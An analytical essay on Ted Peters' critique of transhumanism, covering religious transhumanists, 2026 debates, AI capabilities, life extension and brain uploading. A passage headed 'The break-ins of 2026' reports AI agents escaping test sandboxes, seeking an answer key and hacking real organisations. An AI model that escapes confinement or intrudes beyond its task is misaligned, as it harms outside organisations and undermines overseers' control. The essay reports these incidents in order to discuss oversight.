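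Peters has theological reasons for defending the body. Hughes summarises a 2005 article in which Peters rejected the popular idea that each person has a separate immortal soul. In Genesis God makes a human being out of dirt and breath, and Paul expects the resurrection of the body. Hughes concludes that if the soul emerges from the working of a brain, or consists in a relationship with God, it might also arise in a machine, though Peters would dislike this conclusion.

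Peters cites three writers for support, but they help his case less than he suggests. In the passage he quotes, Tirosh-Samuelson accuses transhumanists of treating biological humanity as having "no right to exist". Peters sums this up as "She wants to keep her body." She surely does, but she objects to replacing the species, and her objection would apply equally to a posthuman made of flesh and blood.

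Peters also cites Brian Alexander, author of *Rapture: How Biotech Became the New Religion* (2003). According to Peters, Alexander too wants to keep his body and prefers the "murky" redemption of religion to technological improvement. But the lines Peters quotes describe the views of transhumanists, who are disappointed with the body and don't expect transcendence from "the murky afterlife of the usual religions". They don't express either wish. If anything, "murky" disparages religion. Judging by its title, the book would have been more useful to Peters as evidence that some people treat biotechnology as a religion.

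The passage Peters quotes from the Vatican's *Communion and Stewardship* is about genetic change and doesn't mention uploading, but it supports him on the importance of the body by saying that a person's inherited biology is part of what makes that person unique. It rules out creating a superhuman on the grounds that the spiritual principle that forms the body isn't open to genetic engineering. This reason is odder than Peters acknowledges, because it sounds more like an argument that nobody could create a superhuman than that nobody should. Peters can't rely heavily on the document anyway, since according to Hughes, he sees no biblical ban on "playing God" and thinks that God made human beings to be "created co-creators", who share in making the world.

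### Believers who combine the two

Some transhumanists have kept their old religion, which they would presumably have to give up if transhumanism were a complete religion. The Mormon Transhumanist Association (2011) reported having 120 members at the end of 2010, 77% of whom belonged to the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints.

Lincoln Cannon co-founded that association in 2006 and led it for ten years, according to the biography printed with Cannon (2026), *Pope Leo Flatters Sister Death*. He thinks Mormonism has always been implicitly transhumanist, because Mormons believe in a God with a body, explain the world in physical terms and expect human beings to become like God partly through their own works. He summarizes his view as "Humanity should learn how to be God." Peters regards that ambition as the sin of Babel, so here he is disagreeing with another openly religious person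 about doctrine rather than exposing a hidden religion. Cannon's Mormonism isn't Gnostic either, since he doesn't reject matter.

In *From Atheism to Religious Transhumanism*, Cannon (2024) argues that secular transhumanists lack the rich aesthetic grounding that religion gives people. He therefore thinks his church can supply something that transhumanism lacks, while Peters thinks transhumanism already has too much religion.

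LaTorra, the Buddhist, gives technology a more modest role. As Peters reports him, LaTorra hopes that material abundance and a much longer life could free people from want and decay. The resulting contentment would give them a basis for the higher Buddhist practices, which they would still have to do themselves.

Among Christians, Micah Redding of the Christian Transhumanist Association describes the enterprise as a conversation. He suggests that people imitate God's creativity and act as the image of God when they make technology, and he wants Christians to argue for relational values inside the transhumanist movement. Ronald Cole-Turner poses a harder challenge to Peters. He agrees that Christian hope isn't limited to what nature or human beings can produce, but he says that God's grace always works through created things, and that technology may be one of them. If he is right, grace might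 transform the will through technology, and Peters' insistence on grace alone wouldn't rule technology out.

### From "plenty good enough" to Transhumanist Christianity

Near the end of the 2019 essay, Peters writes that belonging to *Homo sapiens* is "plenty good enough", because God created people this way and continues to be gracious to them. Five years later he asked what a "Transhumanist Christianity" might look like and joked that some people were ready to sew a Christian transhumanist badge on their denim jackets.

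He is fussy about the grammar. In "Christian transhumanism" the noun is transhumanism, and he doubts that any such thing could exist, since parts of the transhumanist creed may contradict Christian teaching about sin and salvation. In "Transhumanist Christianity" the noun, which bears the weight, is Christianity. He sets three conditions:

1. Christians must thank God for human creativity, which discourages them from idolising what they make.
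2. They must treat technology as a means only, and take their ends from religion.
3. They must be realistic about sin and rely on God's grace for salvation.

Peters's position has changed less than it seems. He rejected the need to become gods in 2019 and still rejects it. In 2024 he also largely endorses the philosopher Benedikt Paul Göcke, who would let people improve human abilities but not replace human beings with posthumans.

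Peters' new position makes his 2019 claim that transhumanism is a religion harder to defend, though. He quotes Wesley J. Smith, a Christian critic, who says that a person can no more be a Christian transhumanist than a Christian Muslim. That follows if transhumanism is a religion, but not if it is a collection of hopes and techniques from which people can choose, and Transhumanist Christianity makes sense only on the second view. In a later Substack post, Peters wrote that AI, intelligence amplification "and even H+" can be tools for Christian ministry. He would be more consistent if he said that some transhumanists have made a religion of transhumanism.

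### The 2026 debates

In 2026 Peters ran a Substack series in which scholars debated whether society should support AI for enhancing humanity "and even generating a posthuman species". Tirosh-Samuelson argued against this in Peters' *Debating AI, Post-Humanity, and Hava Tirosh-Samuelson*. She described AI as transhumanism's major accomplishment and blamed it for lost jobs, loneliness and the power of a few rich technologists, among many other things. She acknowledged that it had done good in medicine and called for careful regulation.

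Arvin Gouw, a medical researcher and theologian who had edited a book on religious transhumanism with Peters, replied that she was conflating AI, enhancement, transhumanism and posthumanism. A doctor who uses AI to diagnose cancer isn't replacing humanity, and an implant that restores movement to a paralysed patient is a treatment. Treating all these as stages of one process makes the extinction of *Homo sapiens* look inevitable, and Gouw pointed out that she herself criticised transhumanists for believing in inevitability.

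Gouw wasn't criticizing Peters, but some of his criticism applies to the 2019 essay, in which Peters moves from smart watches to brain chips to uploaded minds as though each led to the next. Gouw also thought Tirosh-Samuelson's notion of human nature was too static. He prefers to start from Christ as the model of what human beings will become, and he wonders whether God might use AI in that process. The same objection could be raised against Peters' 2019 statement that "We were created by God this way", though by 2024 Peters too was describing future human nature in terms of the risen Christ.

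Gouw ended by agreeing with much of what she had said, and he warned that enhancement could become "Pelagian self-salvation". Pelagius, a Christian teacher active around 400, held that people can choose the good by their own powers. Pelagianism fits Peters' complaint better than Gnosticism does. It does not imply hatred of the body, so it covers life extension as well as uploading, and it directly concerns whether people need grace.

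Peters opened the same exchange with *Magnifica Humanitas*, the first encyclical of Pope Leo XIV, released on 25 May 2026. The Vatican Observatory's *Pope Leo XIV's First Encyclical on Artificial Intelligence* shows that it begins with a choice between building a new Tower of Babel and building a better city. Peters had also used Babel in 2019. He quotes paragraph 117, where Leo separates the use of technology within a "human-centered, relational vision" from an outlook that belittles human limits and "promises a purely technical form of salvation". Peters rightly takes this as support for his warning against worshipping technology. But Leo condemns an outlook and leaves room for the technology, which is closer to Peters's 2024 position than to his claim that transhumanism as a whole is a religion.

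Tirosh-Samuelson claims more boldly that the Pope is on her side. She puts in quotation marks, as if from the encyclical, a sentence saying that society should not support AI for enhancing humanity or generating a posthuman species. The sentence is Peters' debating proposition with "not" added, so it is unlikely to be Leo's wording. Christian transhumanists didn't treat the encyclical as an attack. *On the Magnificence of Humanity*, a response from their side, praises its pastoral approach and takes from it the question of what these technologies will do for "the least among us".

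Two episodes later Calvin Mercer gave the proposition a qualified yes. He reversed the charge of pride, arguing that it is arrogant to assume that only beings in the present human form could matter spiritually, and he too cited Babel. He added that Paul expected the resurrected to have an imperishable "spiritual body", so Christians already believe that people can change radically and remain themselves. In his rebuttal Peters kept mostly to what they agreed on and asked, "Need I say more?", but he didn't say whether Christians should welcome a posthuman species.

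## The forecasts about AI, longer life and mind uploading since 2019

The question of whether Christians should welcome a posthuman species becomes urgent only if somebody can make one. When Peters submitted his essay in January 2019, he thought computers were nowhere near that point. He wrote that no computer could interpret words that depend on context or "leap to insight". He also wrote that there was "nobody home in a computer", meaning that it had no sense of self, no agency, and no goals or values of its own.

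### Words, insight and goals

The remark about words was fair at the time. Researchers used to test machines on sentences such as "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big", where changing "big" to "small" changes what "it" refers to. On WinoGrande, a large set of such puzzles released later in 2019, people scored 94% and the best program about 79%.

Language models have since become much better at ordinary questions. In November 2026 researchers at Google published *Humanity's First Exam*, a set of 544 questions that people find easy. They built it from questions that some model had got wrong. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right on repeated tries and close variants. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers.

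Peters gives a more everyday example in an August 2026 post, *Debating AI, Post-Humanity, and Carolina Sanz de la Fuente*. His son wanted a number plate for a car that the family had named Toaster. The name was too long, so his son asked Anthropic's model Claude about "TOSTR". Claude replied that most people would get it, especially with context. His son concluded that Claude wasn't as smart as its reputation suggested. But judging whether strangers will understand those five letters takes the feel for context that "The Ebullient Transhumanist and the Sober Theologian" said no computer had.

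Peters' suggestion about insight, that machines merely calculate faster than people, has held up less well. Somebody used the AI model Fable to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing claim in algebra. The mathematician Terence Tao wrote in July 2026 that the counterexample was extremely quick to check and highly unlikely to be found by brute force.

In November OpenAI released an AI-generated proof about matrix multiplication, the standard way of combining two square grids of numbers. Andreas Maier, who wrote about the proof that month, explains that for large grids with n rows, the minimum work grows as n to the power 9/4. Many researchers had expected the power to be 2, so a program that only repeated received opinion would have got it wrong. Someone could still define insight as the experience of suddenly seeing the answer, but then the claim about insight would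 be a claim about consciousness, and the proofs wouldn't settle it.

Agency is harder to judge because the word covers several abilities. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI, measures the length of tasks that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, based on how long they take skilled humans. The figure was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026 it was up to 27 hours for public models on a newer and harder set of tasks. A task of that length requires setting intermediate goals and changing them when something fails.

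Some systems can work out a goal that nobody has stated. The ARC-AGI-3 test consists of unfamiliar games without instructions, so the player has to discover what counts as winning. Leading models scored under 1% in March 2026. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard version and 100% with a set-up adapted for OpenAI's models.

These models still seem to lack good judgment, which Peters values and lists as the last of his seven marks of intelligence. In November 2026, the research group Epoch AI gave six of them tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of employees on any task. They relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the important findings. In all these tests a person supplied the task, so the tests show that machines can pursue goals but not that machines choose what to care about.

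### Kurzweil's dates

Kurzweil's 2024 book, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, keeps his earlier forecasts that AI will reach the human level by 2029 and that the Singularity will follow in about 2045. *Hopes and Hazards of Artificial Intelligence*, a research brief by Molhoek and Peters (2024, revised June 2025), quotes the book's definition of the Singularity, in which people will "merge with the superintelligence we are creating" and their intelligence will expand millions of times over. A machine that improved itself while humans stayed the same wouldn't meet that definition.

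Companies report that AI already helps build new AI models. OpenAI estimated that in October 2026 its agents completed 46% of their assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours without human help, up from 23% in March. Google DeepMind reported that month that AI wrote most of its production code but hadn't significantly sped up its AI progress, since about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of its leaders, nevertheless called AI's help in building new models a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains.

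AI speeds up parts of AI research, but inventing new methods is harder. Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they hadn't seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, so in that test AI couldn't replace the researchers' best ideas.

All this makes Kurzweil's 2029 date look much less fanciful than it did when Peters was writing. There is far less support for the merger Kurzweil expects by 2045. Brain implants have let paralysed people move a cursor by thinking, but this only requires getting signals out of the brain. The chip Peters describes, which would put Wikipedia into the mind, would have to send information into the brain.

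Peters has wavered about these forecasts. In *Cybertheology and the Ethical Dimensions of Artificial Superintelligence*, Peters (2024) relies on Erik Larson, a critic of AI forecasts, who complains that nobody has a theory of how processing data turns into thinking. Peters also quotes the AI researcher Mounir Shita, who likens the hoped-for step to "sprinkling a little magic" on algorithms. Larson is right that the theory is missing, but engineers have often built things before anyone could explain them. Molhoek and Peters were less dismissive in their brief, where they said that a global takeover by AI was suddenly "looking realistic to experts in the know". They also list Kurzweil among the signatories of a 2023 statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, a more sober view than Peters' title attributes to transhumanists.

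### Selfhood as the test of intelligence

Peters has put more weight on the self as machines have improved. *Machine Intelligence, Artificial General Intelligence, Super-Intelligence, and Human Dignity* (Peters, 2025) argues that selfhood is essential to intelligence, so a machine without a self calculates but isn't yet intelligent. Peters thinks artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match human abilities, is "unlikely though not impossible". He says language models "do nothing but sentence completion" using statistics and a huge store of web text. He expects AGI would need a different design, perhaps with a body, emotions and empathy.

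"Sentence completion" is a reasonable description of how a language model produces its output, one small piece of text at a time. It leaves out the later training, in which developers reward the model for solving problems, and the software that lets the model run programs and respond to the results. The description also does not limit what a model can do, because completing a sentence correctly can require a new proof, as with "The exponent of matrix multiplication is".

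A year later Peters sounded more impressed. In his exchange with Mercer, he asked whether posthuman superintelligence was theoretically possible and said a colleague, Paul Chung, would answer yes. "With Large Language Models, we are almost there," Peters wrote. He may have been reporting Chung's opinion, but he gave no sign of disagreeing and didn't mention sentence completion.

His criterion is difficult to apply because he defines the self in two ways. The 2025 article describes it in one part as a "centered consciousness" that views the world from its own perspective, and in another as an agent that sets goals and tries to reach them, "whether conscious or unconscious". Researchers have no agreed test for consciousness, but they can look for an unconscious agent by watching what a system does. The long tasks and unexplained games are therefore relevant evidence under the second definition.

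Peters might reply that the goals must come from the machine itself, since he asks for "self-generated intentionality". But he also finds goals in the simplest organisms, which seek food and avoid harm. Natural selection gave microbes these goals, much as training gives a model its tendencies. If a machine's goals don't count because they came from outside, then a microbe's goals shouldn't count either, and many human goals probably shouldn't.

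Peters' favourite scholar in this field, the computer scientist and theologian Noreen Herzfeld, shows the limits of testing. In *Debating AI. Noreen Herzfeld asks*, Peters published her comments on a July 2026 paper from Anthropic. The company's researchers had found what looked like a workspace inside Claude, where they could read some of the concepts the model was using to reach an answer, including ones that might never appear in the answer itself. When the word "China" comes up, for example, the workspace might hold "Mandarin" and "renminbi".

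Herzfeld grants that this resembles access consciousness, which means having information available for reasoning. She denies that Claude has phenomenal consciousness, or felt experience. It can connect "swing" with "happy", but it has never felt a swing lift it into the air. Anthropic too notes that its experiments don't show that Claude can feel anything, though they also don't show that it can't. Herzfeld's denial rests on her philosophical view that experience needs a body, not on a finding about Claude. Peters agrees with her and concludes that Claude "remains a tool".

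The answer matters because Peters thinks a machine self might deserve dignity. He takes his idea of dignity from Immanuel Kant, who held that a person has intrinsic worth and that nobody may treat a person merely as a means. Peters says that if a machine became an intelligent self, people might be obliged to treat it as an end, especially if it claimed dignity for itself. But such a claim is a poor sign that a machine deserves dignity, because language models learn from the writings of people who often claim it, and developers can train a model to make the claim or to avoid it.

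Other religious thinkers disagree about the value of the self. Marius Dorobantu, an Orthodox theologian, sees no theological reason to deny a machine with a real self the treatment it deserves, and thinks Christians might rejoice in a new neighbour. Primož Krašovec, a Slovenian scholar who draws on Buddhism, welcomes machine intelligence because it has no self, and so none of the craving that distorts human thought. On his view, the self, which Peters treats as essential to intelligence, is a defect.

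Peters also applies a stricter test to machines than to people. In his August 2026 post about Sanz de la Fuente, an ethicist who would grant AI some kind of dignity, Peters defends the belief that human dignity is inborn and doesn't depend on anyone's excellence. He worries that if dignity came from particular qualities, enhanced beings might compete for more of it. Yet he makes a machine's dignity depend on a quality, selfhood. He would never apply that test to a newborn baby, who has no real plans.

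### The break-ins of 2026

An OpenAI model had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Around the start of August 2026, in his exchange with Tirosh-Samuelson, Peters compared the model to an escaped tiger that had become "an aggressive predator on its own". He added that Claude had "gone rogue" and hacked three other companies, and asked whether the Silicon Valley zoo needed higher fences.

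He didn't mention that both companies had been testing how well their models could hack. Cameron (2026), in *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack*, explains that OpenAI's agent got out of its confined test environment through a software flaw nobody there knew about. Toohey (2026), in *To ace a hacking test, AI broke out*, reports that OpenAI had switched off its models' safety restrictions for the test and that the models were trying to get the answer key.

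The Anthropic cases were more of an accident. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 test runs and found three incidents, the earliest from April, according to ABC News' *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (2026). The tiger comparison looks wrong here, given the details in Xinhua's *Anthropic discloses real-world cyber evaluation incidents involving AI models* (2026). The testers had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with an outside partner had left the connection on. The models mistook real organisations' systems for part of the exercise and got in through weaknesses such as poor passwords. Two of the three organisations hadn't noticed. Anthropic found no evidence of lasting harm or stolen sensitive data.

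None of these incidents required an AI to have a self. OpenAI's agent pursued the goal it was given in a test by a route nobody had requested, and Anthropic's models acted on false information about where they were. The danger therefore doesn't depend on Peters' criterion, and a government shouldn't wait for proof of machine selfhood before acting. Green's phrase, quoted in the essay, about AI doing evil "at the bidding of its human masters" also doesn't fully fit the OpenAI case, because people had told the agent to hack, but not to hack Hugging Face.

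Peters' practical advice doesn't depend on AI having a self either. He wants public policy to monitor AI's growing abilities and keep AI under human oversight, and he reports sympathetically on a petition in which AI company employees asked the US government to support ways of pacing AI development. In *Debating AI, Post-Humanity, and Ahmed Khater*, he endorses public guardrails "enthusiastically". Khater, a scholar of Islamic law, points out that jurists long ago worked out who is liable when someone causes harm through a tool, a trained animal or a hired worker. Courts could apply the same reasoning to AI by asking who designed it, deployed it or neglected to supervise it.

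In 2025 Peters had been less sure about guardrails. He feared that if governments stopped AGI, people might never learn whether a machine could become a self, and that if they allowed it and then forced it to obey, they might become slave owners. He hasn't resolved that dilemma, but requiring labs to check their internet connections before a hacking test would do little to worsen it.

### Living to 1,000

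De Grey's forecast of thousand-year lives relies on what he calls longevity escape velocity, where treatments would improve so quickly that each year they added more than a year to the time a person had left. Early treatments could fall short of a complete cure for ageing as long as they kept people alive until the next ones arrived.

If a young adult had a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying in any year, and treatments kept the risk at that level for good, the average remaining life would be 1 divided by 0.001, or about 1,000 years. The arithmetic is sound, but the difficulty is keeping the risk constant, because at present it climbs steeply with age.

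Peters nearly conceded the point in 2019 because life expectancy was still rising. More recent studies make that a weak reason. In a 2024 study, S. Jay Olshansky and colleagues analysed deaths from 1990 to 2019 in the eight countries with the longest-lived populations, along with Hong Kong and the United States, and found that gains in life expectancy had slowed overall. They concluded that unless someone markedly slows ageing itself, no more than about 15% of women and 5% of men are likely to reach 100.

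In 2025, José Andrade and colleagues published life expectancy forecasts for people in 23 rich countries, grouped by year of birth. Life expectancy rose by about five and a half months with each birth year from 1900 to 1938. For people born from 1939 to 2000, six forecasting methods gave gains of roughly two and a half to three and a half months per birth year. More than half of the slowdown came from death rates among children under five, which had already fallen so far that little further gain was possible. Much of the earlier rise came from saving children, so it was never good evidence that anyone was learning to stop ageing.

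Neither study refutes de Grey, because he is predicting a new kind of treatment rather than the continuation of a trend. The relevant evidence for that comes from trials, and the best results are in mice. In 2025 researchers at the Max Planck Institute for Biology of Ageing reported that two drugs, rapamycin and trametinib, together lengthened mice's lives by about 30%, more than either drug did alone. If the whole effect carried over to people, which is an optimistic assumption, someone who would have lived to 80 would live to about 104.

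Human trials have found much smaller effects, and they haven't measured lifespan. In the double-blind PEARL trial, reported in 2025, researchers gave volunteers aged 50 to 85 either a placebo or one of two doses of rapamycin each week for 48 weeks. Among the 114 people who finished, those on the drug had no significant change in abdominal fat, the main outcome. Women on the higher dose gained some lean tissue and reported less pain.

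Another 2025 study used data from 777 people aged 70 or over in a Swiss trial. Those who took a gram of omega-3 a day for three years aged about three to four months less than those who did not, according to several tests that estimate biological age from chemical marks on DNA. Nobody yet knows whether slowing aging as measured by these tests makes people live longer.

Kirkwood's "emphatically yes" to intervening in ageing has therefore held up well. He explained that damage builds up in cells throughout life because the body devotes limited resources to repair, and drugs can evidently shift the balance between damage and repair in mice. These results are still far from longevity escape velocity.

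### Copying a brain

Uploading would begin with a scan, which present methods can only do on a dead brain. Technicians preserve the tissue, cut it into slices thousands of times thinner than a millimetre and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. Software lines up the pictures, traces every nerve cell from slice to slice and marks the synapses, where one cell passes signals to another. People then correct the software's mistakes. The result is a connectome, or wiring diagram.

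Emulating a brain takes more than a wiring diagram, which shows which cells connect but not everything about how they behave. Researchers must also work out how easily each cell fires, whether it excites or quietens its neighbours, how strong each connection is and how it changes with learning. They then turn these findings into equations, run them on a computer and compare the result with a living brain. Kurzweil's description of uploading, which Peters quotes, requires a scan of the brain's "salient details", but nobody knows how fine those details are.

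In October 2024 the FlyWire consortium published a complete wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, with 139,255 nerve cells and more than 50 million synapses. A human brain has about 86 billion nerve cells, roughly 600,000 times as many. In mammals, researchers have mapped only fragments. In 2025 the MICrONS project reported on a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex with about 523 million synapses, and it had also recorded the activity of some 75,000 of the cells while the mouse was alive. Researchers at Harvard and Google described a similar-sized piece of human cortex in 2024. The data for that piece took up 1.4 million gigabytes, and a whole human brain has more than a million times its volume.

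Working models are cruder than the maps. In 2024, Philip Shiu and colleagues turned the fly's wiring into a simulation. When they switched on the cells that taste sugar, activity spread to the cells that extend the fly's feeding tube, as it does in a real fly. But they gave every nerve cell the same simple firing rule, and the model couldn't learn. In 2025, a team that included the Allen Institute used a Japanese supercomputer to simulate an entire mouse cortex, with about 9 million nerve cells and 26 billion synapses. That simulation combined data from many animals, whereas an upload would have to copy one particular person.

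If someone eventually manages to upload the mind of a woman named Anna, the upload would remember her childhood and lying down in the scanner, and it would insist that it was Anna. It would say the same things whether Anna had survived or had died and been replaced by a perfect imitation, so no test of its behaviour could distinguish the two cases.

The difficulty is clearer if the scan does no harm. Anna gets up and goes home while the upload starts running. She and the upload can't both be the person who lay down, because then they would be the same person, yet one could be asleep while the other was awake. Most people would say the woman who went home is Anna. If so, it is hard to see how killing her during the scan would turn the upload into her.

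Some philosophers accept this and think it matters less than it seems. Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that people should care about whether their memories, character and intentions continue, not whether the result is strictly the same person. Kurzweil also saw the problem with copies and proposed replacing the brain gradually instead. This would avoid creating a second Anna, but it doesn't show that the first would still exist at the end.

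Peters hardly discusses whether an upload would be the same person as the original. If it wouldn't be, cybernetic immortality would fail even if the technology worked perfectly. When Kurzweil calls future machines human, Peters asks "Still human? Really?", but that question is about what kind of being the upload is. He may have been careful here because his own view raises a similar problem. He expects God to raise the dead in a new body and doesn't believe in a separate soul that could carry the person from death to resurrection, so he too has to explain why the one who rises is the one who died and not a very good copy.
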